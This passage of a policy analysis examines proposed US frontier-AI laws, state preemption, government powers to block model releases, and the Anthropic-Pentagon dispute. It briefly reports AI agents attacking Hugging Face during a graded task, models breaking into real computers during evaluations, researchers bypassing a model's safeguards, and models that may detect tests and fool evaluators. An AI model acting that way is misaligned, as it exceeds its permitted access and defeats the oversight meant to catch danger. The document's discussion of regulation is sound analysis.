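Two days later, 20 organizations and five individuals wrote to the Senate's leaders with their minimum terms. The signatories of the letter, published by ARI (2026), included Consumer Reports, Common Sense Media, the Institute for Family Studies and Encode, as well as Alex Bores, the author of New York's RAISE Act. They made three demands:

- The government, not the companies, should set binding safety standards.
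- Independent evaluations should be mandatory, including before a company uses a model internally.
- Federal law should leave states free to go further.

Neither company's June proposal would have met these terms. Both would have let developers write their own safety frameworks, and both raised the possibility of overriding state laws on frontier risks. Anthropic's proposal came closer on evaluation because evaluators would assess a developer's most capable models, but it did not require a review before each release or internal use.

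### The three bills in December

According to Hashim and colleagues, all three December bills would set up a new regulator in the Commerce Department and a system of evaluations, and would let the government block dangerous models. The bills differ on who does the testing and on what happens before anyone has reached a decision.

| Proposal | Who evaluates models | How the government could stop one | State laws on frontier risks |
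|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's blueprint, June | CAISI and private assessors | It could only recommend changes | Overridden once a comprehensive federal framework exists |
| Anthropic's framework, June | Private evaluators, perhaps later a government agency | Options including bans and limits on use | Overridden only by a federal law at least as strong as the framework |
| FRONTIER Act, July | Licensed private evaluators | An emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | New state duties barred |
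| Senate draft, September | Not settled | A block that the developer could challenge in court | Overridden |
| Revised FRONTIER Act, December | Private evaluators | A power to block | Stronger laws survive |
| MONITOR Act, December | Private evaluators | By withholding approval | Stronger laws survive |
| SAFE AI Act, December | Government staff inside the companies | A block or an emergency order from the Commerce Secretary | Stronger laws survive |

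Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act is the least prescriptive of the three. It sets no binding federal safety standards, so it would not meet the coalition's first demand. Hazel could start selling its model on May 1 unless the government blocked it, and an evaluator's bad report would mainly be evidence for the decision to block. The bill is close to Anthropic's June framework and far from OpenAI's, because a developer could not simply publish its disagreement and go ahead.

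Senator Adam Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act on December 3. In September, he had praised the idea of putting independent monitors inside AI companies and argued that the law should require every AI company to have them (Schiff, 2026, *With AI Rapidly Evolving, Congress Cannot Afford to Sit on its Hands*). His bill goes further and would require developers to get approval before releasing an advanced model. Altman asked the Senate for roughly the same requirement in 2023, but OpenAI ruled it out in June 2026.

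Under strict licensing, Hazel could not start selling on May 1 without the government's approval, even if the government had failed to act. OpenAI's plan would instead let a developer release its model if CAISI missed the deadline. Licensing would better protect the public from untested models, but a developer could lose weeks of sales because the regulator had too few staff.

Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer published an outline of the SAFE AI Act on November 19 and later a discussion draft. Under the proposal, government evaluators would work inside the companies and test models before staff or customers used them. The models would have to meet the government's safety standards. The proposal would meet all three of the coalition's demands if government evaluators count as independent.

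It is also the first of these bills to deal directly with the speed of development. CAISI could make companies "adhere to bounds on the rate of growth in capabilities" or limit what goes into development, possibly including computing power. It could also require a certain level of human oversight. Hashim and colleagues conclude that CAISI could in effect ban fully automated AI research.

None of the companies' June proposals went nearly as far, but in his November principles Amodei did ask for embedded evaluators and limits on how fast capabilities advance. He published them 11 days after the sponsors released their outline. The main remaining difference is probably who does the testing, since Amodei would also accept private testers with a government license.

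SAFE would make developers liable for unintended actions that their models take against other people. The Hugging Face attack fits this description well. Hazel's case is less clear, because a criminal who told the model to shut down a water company would have intended the result. The victims might instead have to argue under ordinary liability law that Hazel had been careless.

Before that, government evaluators would probably have found the weakness in Hazel's filters while staff were still testing the model, and Commerce could have blocked the release. But most of the bill would not take effect for 18 months. Until then, the main protection would be the Secretary's emergency power, which would start almost immediately. The Office of Rep. Sara Jacobs' *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026) describes it as a targeted power for models that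 pose "a serious and immediate danger", with civil penalties for violations of the law. During those 18 months, Hazel could argue, as it would under Anthropic's draft, that a danger without a known attacker was not immediate.

If Congress passed SAFE on the first day of its next session, January 3, 2027, most of it would take effect in July 2028. OpenAI aims to have an automated AI researcher by March 2028, so the limits on automated research might take effect after OpenAI already has one. The reason for the delay is partly practical, since CAISI would need to hire evaluators and write standards. Congress could still make the simplest duties, such as reporting incidents, take effect much earlier.

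### Who would still be able to make state law?

A federal law can set a floor or a ceiling for state rules. Suppose Congress gave developers 15 days to report an incident. If that were a floor, New York could keep its 72-hour deadline, and a developer would have to meet both. If it were a ceiling, New York's deadline would no longer apply.

OpenAI proposes what it calls "reverse federalism" for frontier safety. States would first pass similar laws, and Congress would then replace them with a national standard based on them. States would have some influence over that standard, but it would be a ceiling, so they could not improve on it afterwards.

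Anthropic's June condition, that the federal law must be at least as strong as its own framework, would be hard to apply, although it sounds stricter. The July FRONTIER Act gives the government a stronger emergency power than the framework clearly provides, but its security rules are weaker and its computation threshold is ten times higher. Anthropic's framework doesn't explain how to weigh these differences against each other, so a company could call the bill strong enough or too weak depending on whether it wanted preemption.

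Anthropic's October draft arguably failed this test. It would have overridden state laws on frontier AI and made it harder for the Commerce Department to act than most of the June options would have. Anthropic has promised to rewrite the preemption clause, but Hashim thought the larger danger was that such a law could prevent stronger regulation later, when the risks had grown.

For three years, the Great American AI Act, a House bill, would have displaced state laws "specifically regulating the development" of a model, but not laws about its use or deployment. A court could have put California's law in either category, because it makes developers publish a report when they release a model and describe how they manage risks while building it. DLA Piper wrote in *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) that the wording could preempt the frontier laws in California, New York and Illinois.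 Trahan's office said that Congress would "federalize" these laws and that state attorneys general could enforce the federal version.

FRONTIER's July clause was narrower but had no end date. The sponsors' summary says it would stop states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on developers over catastrophic risks from frontier AI. A state could presumably have kept regulating chatbots for children, but it could not have required, say, an extra test before release in response to a new catastrophic danger.

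The override could also take effect before the federal rules that are supposed to replace state law. The missing evaluation methods that Khan identified in her review for the Institute for Security and Technology make such a gap more likely. The July FRONTIER Act would give large developers a year to publish their first federal safety framework. If a law with that timetable displaced California's on the day it passed, a developer could spend a year with no legal duty to have a framework. If the override lasted three years and required evaluations took 18 months to begin, state law would be displaced for half that period before anyone had done a required evaluation.

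Congress could avoid this gap by leaving each state duty in force until the matching federal duty starts. That is compatible with OpenAI's position, since it wants preemption only once a comprehensive framework exists. However, a framework can be enacted long before it is in operation.

There is still a good case for one national rule. A developer usually releases the same model in every state, so the strictest state can end up setting policy for people who never voted for its legislators. Federal officials can also use classified weapons information that a state auditor could not see. The American Action Forum's *Breaking Down the Great American Artificial Intelligence Act* reports supporters' argument that consistent standards would help innovation and reduce fragmentation.

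Complying with several states' laws is fairly easy so far, because the laws resemble one another. A company can report every incident within 72 hours and satisfy both California and New York. Compliance would become harder if states demanded separate audits of the same model, or if one state required a company to publish a detail that another told it to keep secret. A federal law could deal with those conflicts by making one audit valid in every state, which OpenAI also wants, while still letting states add safety requirements.

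Brad Carson, ARI's president, called the June draft's override a "generational mistake" that would turn the current minimum into a maximum. By December the sponsors of the leading bills had moved toward a similar view. Jacobs calls SAFE "a floor – not a ceiling", and Maloy, its Republican sponsor, says it leaves room for Utah and other states to set their own safeguards. Hashim and colleagues regard the change as a remarkable shift in what is politically acceptable. On this point, the bills now match what Amodei asked for in November, but not what OpenAI wanted in June.

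The change already matters in California, where legislators opened their new session with bills on recursive self-improvement and independent oversight of frontier developers. Newsweek's *California Unveils AI Bills as States Tighten Rules* (2026) notes that the Great American AI Act, as written in June, could conflict with some of these bills. The December bills would generally allow California's rules if they were stronger than the federal ones.

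### Support and prospects

The July FRONTIER Act won over some critics of the June draft. Nat Purser of AVERI called it "the strongest ai safety proposal to date" in a statement published by Capitol Releases, but still asked for improvements. Fathom, a nonprofit that promotes independent AI verification, praised the bill for licensing competing evaluators without writing one testing method into law. Both groups already favored outside auditing, so their support was unsurprising. ARI was more critical, objecting to the permanent override of state law and the developers' role in deciding on releases.

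The companies' views are clearer from their own proposals. Three months after Obernolte and Trahan introduced FRONTIER, Anthropic was showing lawmakers a different bill that Hashim considered much weaker. In September, OpenAI asked Congress to pass mandatory safety rules before adjourning, but its June blueprint conflicts with the blocking power in all three December bills. To support any of them as written, OpenAI would have to accept both a government veto and stricter state laws.

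None of the bills is close to passing. The House sent H.R. 9925 to two committees in July. Obernolte has not formally joined Trahan's revised version, though the two are still talking. Schiff introduced MONITOR a month before the current Congress ends on January 3. Bills that have not passed by then will expire, and their sponsors will have to reintroduce them.

Democrats will control the next Congress, which should help, but they will still need some Republican votes to get an ordinary bill through the Senate and the president's signature to make it law. SAFE has one Republican sponsor, and the other two bills have none. In June the White House was skeptical of strict requirements on companies, according to Axios' *What's inside the House draft bill to regulate AI* (2026), although the White House itself has since restricted models.

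Preemption is the obvious concession for Democrats to offer in exchange for those votes. Obernolte wanted it from the start, and the draft that Thune and Cruz were negotiating in September included it. A bill that can pass may therefore combine a federal power to block models with some limit on what states can add, which would make it closer to FRONTIER in July than to any of the three bills in December.

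## Would a power to block deployments reduce the risk?

All three main bills before Congress in December would let the government block a dangerous model. The best argument for this power is that some harms are permanent. If someone uses a model to design a virus and releases the virus, it will keep spreading after the developer withdraws the model, and lawsuits cannot reverse the deaths it causes.

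Compensation doesn't work at that scale either. Federal agencies value a life saved at roughly $13 million when they decide whether a safety rule is worth its cost. By that measure, a pandemic that killed a million Americans would do $13 trillion of damage, 200 times Anthropic's annualized August revenue. If a developer worth $500 billion sees a 1% chance of such a pandemic, the expected damage is $130 billion, but the developer's own expected loss is only $5 billion because it can't lose more than it has.

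Publishing a warning helps people who can act on it. A driver who reads that a car has bad brakes can buy a different car. Most victims of a virus or a blackout wouldn't be the developer's customers, so they couldn't protect themselves by avoiding the model.

The argument for blocking releases is weaker for models that stay on the developer's servers. Anthropic took Fable 5 and Mythos 5 offline within hours of the government's order in June, so officials can stop most misuse of such a model after its release. They can't do this once a developer has published the weights. Blocking a release therefore helps most with open-weight models and with dangers that a single user could set off within days.

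### How often would the government stop the wrong model?

A power to block deployments could stop more acceptable models than dangerous ones. Suppose, purely for illustration, that developers want to release 1,000 models, of which 20 are too dangerous. A test catches 80% of the dangerous models and wrongly flags 10% of the rest. If the government blocks every flagged model, it stops 16 dangerous models and 98 acceptable ones, and four dangerous models are released. Only 14% of the blocked models are dangerous, because acceptable models are so much more common.

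The government could instead block a model only if a second, equally accurate team agreed. Or it could hold every flagged model for 30 days while specialists examined it more thoroughly. Suppose the specialists recognize 95% of the dangerous models and clear 95% of the acceptable ones.

| Procedure | Dangerous models blocked | Dangerous models released | Acceptable models blocked | Acceptable models released after 30 days |
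|---|---|---|---|---|
| One test | 16 | 4 | 98 | 0 |
| Two tests must agree | 13 | 7 | 10 | 0 |
| 30-day order, then a thorough review | 15 | 5 | 5 | 93 |

Requiring a second test saves 88 acceptable models from being blocked but lets through about three additional dangerous ones. A regulator should therefore prefer the single test only if one dangerous release does more harm than blocking about 28 acceptable models. That is quite possible for a model that could help start a pandemic. The temporary order mostly avoids this choice but causes 93 one-month delays.

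These figures assume the reviewers make unrelated mistakes. Two teams using the same tasks would often miss the same dangerous model, and a model that recognizes tests could fool both.

The results also depend heavily on how many models are dangerous. If 200 of the 1,000 were, the original test would stop 160 of them and 80 acceptable ones, so two thirds of its alarms would be correct. A test that is too crude now might therefore be good enough later, if a larger share of models become dangerous. But with the original proportions and 20 models a year, an agency would raise about two false alarms a year and see a dangerous model only once every two and a half years. It would probably come under pressure to relax its standards long before it could show that the test was useful.

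The order against Fable 5 may have been a false alarm. It followed a report that Amazon researchers had bypassed the model's safeguards. *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI* (Rozenshtein, 2026) reports that David Sacks said the bypass could make a cyber weapon operable and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Fox Business reported that the bypass gave access to the full hacking abilities of Anthropic's more advanced model (*Trump admin says Anthropic's 'recklessness' triggered export controls on latest AI models*).

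Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) disputes this. In Anthropic's tests, several less capable models found the same software vulnerabilities. Amazon's researchers had also got Fable 5 to write code exploiting one of the vulnerabilities, and every model Anthropic tried could do the same. If so, taking Fable 5 offline gave almost no protection, because an attacker could have used another model.

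Anthropic had a lot of money at stake in this account, and the government has not published its evidence. But an independent reviewer could have repeated the comparison with weaker models in a few days, which is a good argument for a quick second review.

Customers lost access to the model for nearly three weeks, and some of the disruption continued afterwards. Anthropic added a filter that blocks the reported technique in over 99% of cases, but it also blocks harmless programming requests more often than before.

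The definition of danger matters as much as the accuracy of the test. Anthropic thinks it is probably impossible to make any model completely resistant to such bypasses. If so, officials who could block a model because of any bypass could block every model. In a statement quoted in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models following U.S. government export ban*, the company said that applying this standard across the industry would "essentially halt all new model deployments". A better rule would be based on how much a bypass adds to what attackers can already do with other tools, which is one of four measures of severity Anthropic has proposed.

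### The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

Officials could also use a blocking power to punish a company for reasons unrelated to its models. The administration's dispute with Anthropic shows how this might happen, although that dispute was about military contracts, not the release of a model.

Anthropic's contract terms prohibited the Defense Department from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. In late 2025 the department asked the company to allow all lawful uses. On February 24, 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. He said that if it refused, he would label it a supply chain risk, or might invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without restrictions. Hegseth was threatening to treat Anthropic both as a danger to national security and as essential.

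Anthropic refused. On February 27, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using its products. Hegseth barred military contractors from any commercial activity with the company, even activity unrelated to the military.

Anthropic won one of its two lawsuits. The judge found that the government had violated the First Amendment by retaliating against Anthropic for its public criticism (U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California, *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment*, August 27, 2026). The judge also found that the government had violated the Fifth Amendment by giving the company no notice or chance to respond, and that Hegseth had exceeded his authority under the statute. The government's entire justification was a four-page memo, which officials wrote after taking two of the three actions that Anthropic challenged. Officials conceded in court that Claude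 was no riskier than any other AI model whose workings nobody can fully inspect. The judge added that the department was free to choose a different supplier.

The other case concerned a separate designation under a 2018 law on procurement security. The D.C. Circuit upheld the designation 2–1 on September 25. Huamani (2026), in *Federal court says US government can label Anthropic a supply chain risk*, quotes the majority's view that the department "reasonably feared" Anthropic might alter Claude so that it wouldn't perform national security work. In April the same court had refused to suspend the designation while the case continued, after weighing the financial harm to one company against the danger of judges managing military technology during a conflict.

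Both cases may go further. Axios expected the government to appeal the California ruling (*Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist*, 2026). In October Anthropic asked the full D.C. Circuit to rehear the other case, arguing that the decision gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The request was still pending in November. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?* (2026), Morse thinks the full court will probably grant the request, because it has overturned three major rulings that favored the executive since 2018.

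The government has a serious argument too, which the America First Policy Institute (AFPI) makes: a company can't expect to become part of military systems and keep a private veto over lawful operations. That is a reason to buy from another supplier, but it doesn't explain why a contractor that makes uniforms should have to stop using Claude in its accounts department.

### Which safeguards would have helped?

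Anthropic's June framework suggests several limits on a power to block deployments. In the dispute, a duty to treat equally capable models alike would probably have helped most, since the government admitted that Claude was no riskier than its competitors. A rule that officials may act only after an independent evaluator finds a danger would also have helped, because the government had no such finding.

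Making the government go to court first would have spared Anthropic the six-month wait for each ruling. An early injunction protected the company in California, but the D.C. Circuit refused to grant one. A startup with a single product might not survive a wait that long.

Much also depends on how far judges defer to officials. Courts tend to defer more to the government on national security, and the government would probably defend many decisions to block a model on those grounds. This may help explain why Anthropic's draft bill, which leaked three weeks after the D.C. Circuit's ruling, would require the court to decide "without deference". But that clause would also make it harder for honest officials with good classified evidence to stop a dangerous model.

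These safeguards would not help if officials could use a different power instead. The June order came in a secret letter without warning. Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* points out that the letter cited a rule on military intelligence in countries such as Russia and China but applied to all foreign nationals. It also casts doubt on whether letting somebody send questions to a model counts as an export. Rozenshtein considers the legal basis plausible but notes that in January the House passed a bill to extend export controls to this kind of remote access, which suggests that existing law may not cover it.

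The standard for lifting the order was just as unclear. Fortune (2026) reported that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick said officials had worked with Anthropic to ensure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. The word could mean resistance to hackers or many other things. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other models with similar abilities. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* describes speculation that officials had singled out Anthropic, and says that the department could end the speculation by publishing its reasons.

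Officials already have cruder powers, so the risk of abuse is a reason to write a blocking law carefully rather than to reject one. But a new law would reduce that risk only if it also stopped officials from using the old powers for the same purpose. The July FRONTIER Act tried to do this in part.

### Would a blocking law be constitutional?

The California ruling gives some idea of what due process requires. In a real emergency, the government can act first and hold a hearing afterwards. Otherwise it must notify the company, disclose the unclassified evidence and let the company reply. The D.C. Circuit had recently applied the same principle to Hesai, a Chinese company that the Pentagon had listed as a military company. A ten-day emergency order with a prompt hearing would probably meet this standard if officials could show why they couldn't wait.

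It is harder to say whether free speech protections cover AI models. A federal appeals court ruled in 2000 that the First Amendment protects computer source code, but that ruling may not extend to model weights, which are lists of numbers that no one can read. In 2025, at an early stage of a case against Character.AI, a federal judge in Florida declined to treat a chatbot's output as speech. A lawsuit filed on June 23 over the Fable order argues that the model and its answers are "informational materials", a category that Congress exempts from some sanctions to protect the exchange of ideas.

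If the courts decide that releasing a model is speech, a block would be a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before it is published. The Supreme Court rarely allows these. In *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), it required film censors to go to court quickly and prove their case there. A blocking law with the same procedure would be more likely to survive a court challenge. Basing blocks on what a model can do, such as hacking into a power station, rather than on the opinions in its answers would also help.

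### What a block at release would miss

A ban on public release would not have prevented the summer's loss-of-control incidents, because they did not depend on customers using the models. The agents that attacked Hugging Face were working on a graded task, and the Claude models that broke into real computers did so during an outside evaluator's tests.

A block might even increase the danger inside a company. If Hazel, the hypothetical developer whose model could hack into utilities, couldn't sell that model, it could use the computing power meant for customers to run the model on its own research, possibly with fewer safeguards. The obvious remedy is to cover training and internal use as well, as the SAFE AI Act and Amodei's November principles would, but this works only if evaluators have good access. A block also wouldn't stop someone who stole the model's weights from using them.

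Foreign developers also limit what a block can achieve. If a Chinese company can publish an equally capable open-weight model six months later, blocking the American one delays access to those capabilities by at most six months. Software companies could still use that time to find and repair vulnerabilities before attackers had the same tools.

Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to a small group of partners for defensive work because they could do that work only with access to the model. The June order cut them off too. The government restored access for some US organizations after two weeks, while others waited longer. CyberScoop also expects Fable 5's new filters to make the model harder to use for defensive security. A blocking law should let officials stop a general release while keeping the model available to people defending against the damage it could do.

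### Evidence from medicines

Drug regulators have blocked products for decades, and researchers have tried to measure the downsides. In the best-known success, Frances Kelsey, a reviewer at the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), held up the approval of thalidomide from 1960 because she wanted better evidence that it was safe. The drug caused severe birth defects in about 10,000 children, nearly all of them in other countries.

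Approval doesn't guarantee safety, though. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and the manufacturer withdrew it in 2004. An FDA scientist and colleagues estimated that the drug had caused between 88,000 and 140,000 extra cases of serious heart disease in the United States. A 2017 study by Nicholas Downing and colleagues found that about a third of 222 new drugs and biological treatments approved by the FDA between 2001 and 2010 later had a significant safety problem, such as a new warning of serious harm. Companies withdrew only three of them. Doctors could manage most dangers that the original trials missed because they kept looking for them.

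Slow approval also causes deaths. In 1992 Congress let the FDA charge companies fees to hire more reviewers. The economist Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster approvals saved 140,000 to 310,000 years of life, while drugs that companies later withdrew for safety reasons led to the loss of at most 56,000. On these figures, the old delays did more harm than the extra mistakes that came with faster approval.

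The fees came with deadlines, which may have caused some of those mistakes. Daniel Carpenter and colleagues reported in 2008 that drugs approved just before a deadline were more likely to have serious safety problems later. FDA staff disputed some of the data, but Downing and colleagues also found more problems among drugs approved close to a deadline. OpenAI's proposal could create a similar risk, because a developer could release its model if CAISI ran out of time. More reviewers would be a better solution than a stricter deadline.

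Delaying a new AI model probably harms the public less than delaying a new medicine. A patient waiting for a new cancer drug may have no other treatment, while someone waiting for a new model can usually use one that is a few months older. The harm would be greater if the new model could do something much more valuable than its predecessor, such as find cures. A delay can also be expensive for the developer, even when the public loses little.

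### How far does the comparison with aviation hold?

Amodei wants a regulator like the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), and the comparison is reasonable in some respects. Passengers can't judge whether an aircraft is safe, manufacturers know more about their products than officials do, and the regulator can ground an aircraft that turns out to be dangerous.

The Boeing 737 MAX shows how such a system can fail. The FAA had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing's own employees, and it approved the aircraft in 2017 without fully understanding a new flight control system. A crash in October 2018 killed 189 people. FAA analysts then estimated that, without a repair, the fleet could have about 15 more fatal crashes over its lifetime. The agency let the aircraft keep flying while Boeing worked on the software, and grounded it only after a second crash killed 157 people in March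 2019. The grounding lasted 20 months.

The FAA had the legal power to prevent the second crash and a written estimate of the danger, but it was unwilling to act on that estimate against a major manufacturer. An AI regulator could make the same mistake, particularly under Anthropic's June framework, in which developers would run most of the tests.

Blocking deployments is harder in AI than in aviation. Engineers understand why aircraft fail, and the FAA checks each design against detailed requirements that draw on a century of accidents. Nobody has equivalent requirements for preventing loss of control of an AI system. Unlike an aircraft, an AI model may also behave differently when it detects that it is being tested.

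AI also changes faster than aviation. Certifying a new type of aircraft takes five to nine years. Amodei points out in his June essay that AI models could hardly program four years earlier and now do most of the programming at the leading developers. A regulator that took as long as the FAA would approve models after they had become obsolete.

Aviation became safe through accident investigation as well as certification. An independent government board investigates every serious accident, publishes its findings and recommends changes to the whole industry. AI developers could adopt accident investigation immediately, since it requires no reliable way to predict which models are dangerous. But it works only if society survives the accidents it learns from, which makes it less suited to risks that could kill a million people.

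### Could liability or insurance do the job instead?

Liability makes a company pay for the harm it causes but lets it decide whether to release a model. This works fairly well for moderate damage. The blackouts that Hazel's model might cause had an expected cost of $720 million a year. If Hazel had to pay for them, it would spend $100 million on filters that halved the risk, without an official having to decide whether the danger was imminent.

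The victims would have to win their case first. They might need to show that the attackers couldn't have succeeded with a different model, and Hazel would blame the criminals. Khan notes that the other requirements in OpenAI's blueprint depend on liability for their force, but the blueprint doesn't settle such questions. Anthropic's June framework does specify that following the federal rules would not give a developer immunity or even a presumption that it had acted properly under state law.

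A developer couldn't pay for the damage from the largest disasters, so the law professor Gabriel Weil has proposed imposing punitive damages after smaller accidents that show a company was risking a much larger one. If a model caused a $10 million outage and could easily have caused a $100 billion one, the company would pay for some of the larger risk as well as for the actual damage. This gives companies a reason to be careful before a catastrophe, but only if a smaller accident happens first and a jury can estimate how much worse it could have been.

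Insurers could also act as private regulators by charging careless developers more or refusing to cover them. But insurers base their prices on past losses, and there have been no AI catastrophes. In late 2025 the Financial Times reported that several large insurers had asked American regulators for permission to exclude AI from some policies.

Nuclear power is the closest precedent. Every large American plant must have about $500 million of private insurance, and the operators share the cost of a bigger accident up to a total of roughly $16 billion. The law limits their liability beyond that. Operators still need a licence from the nuclear regulator, and Congress didn't rely on insurance to decide which plants were safe enough to run.
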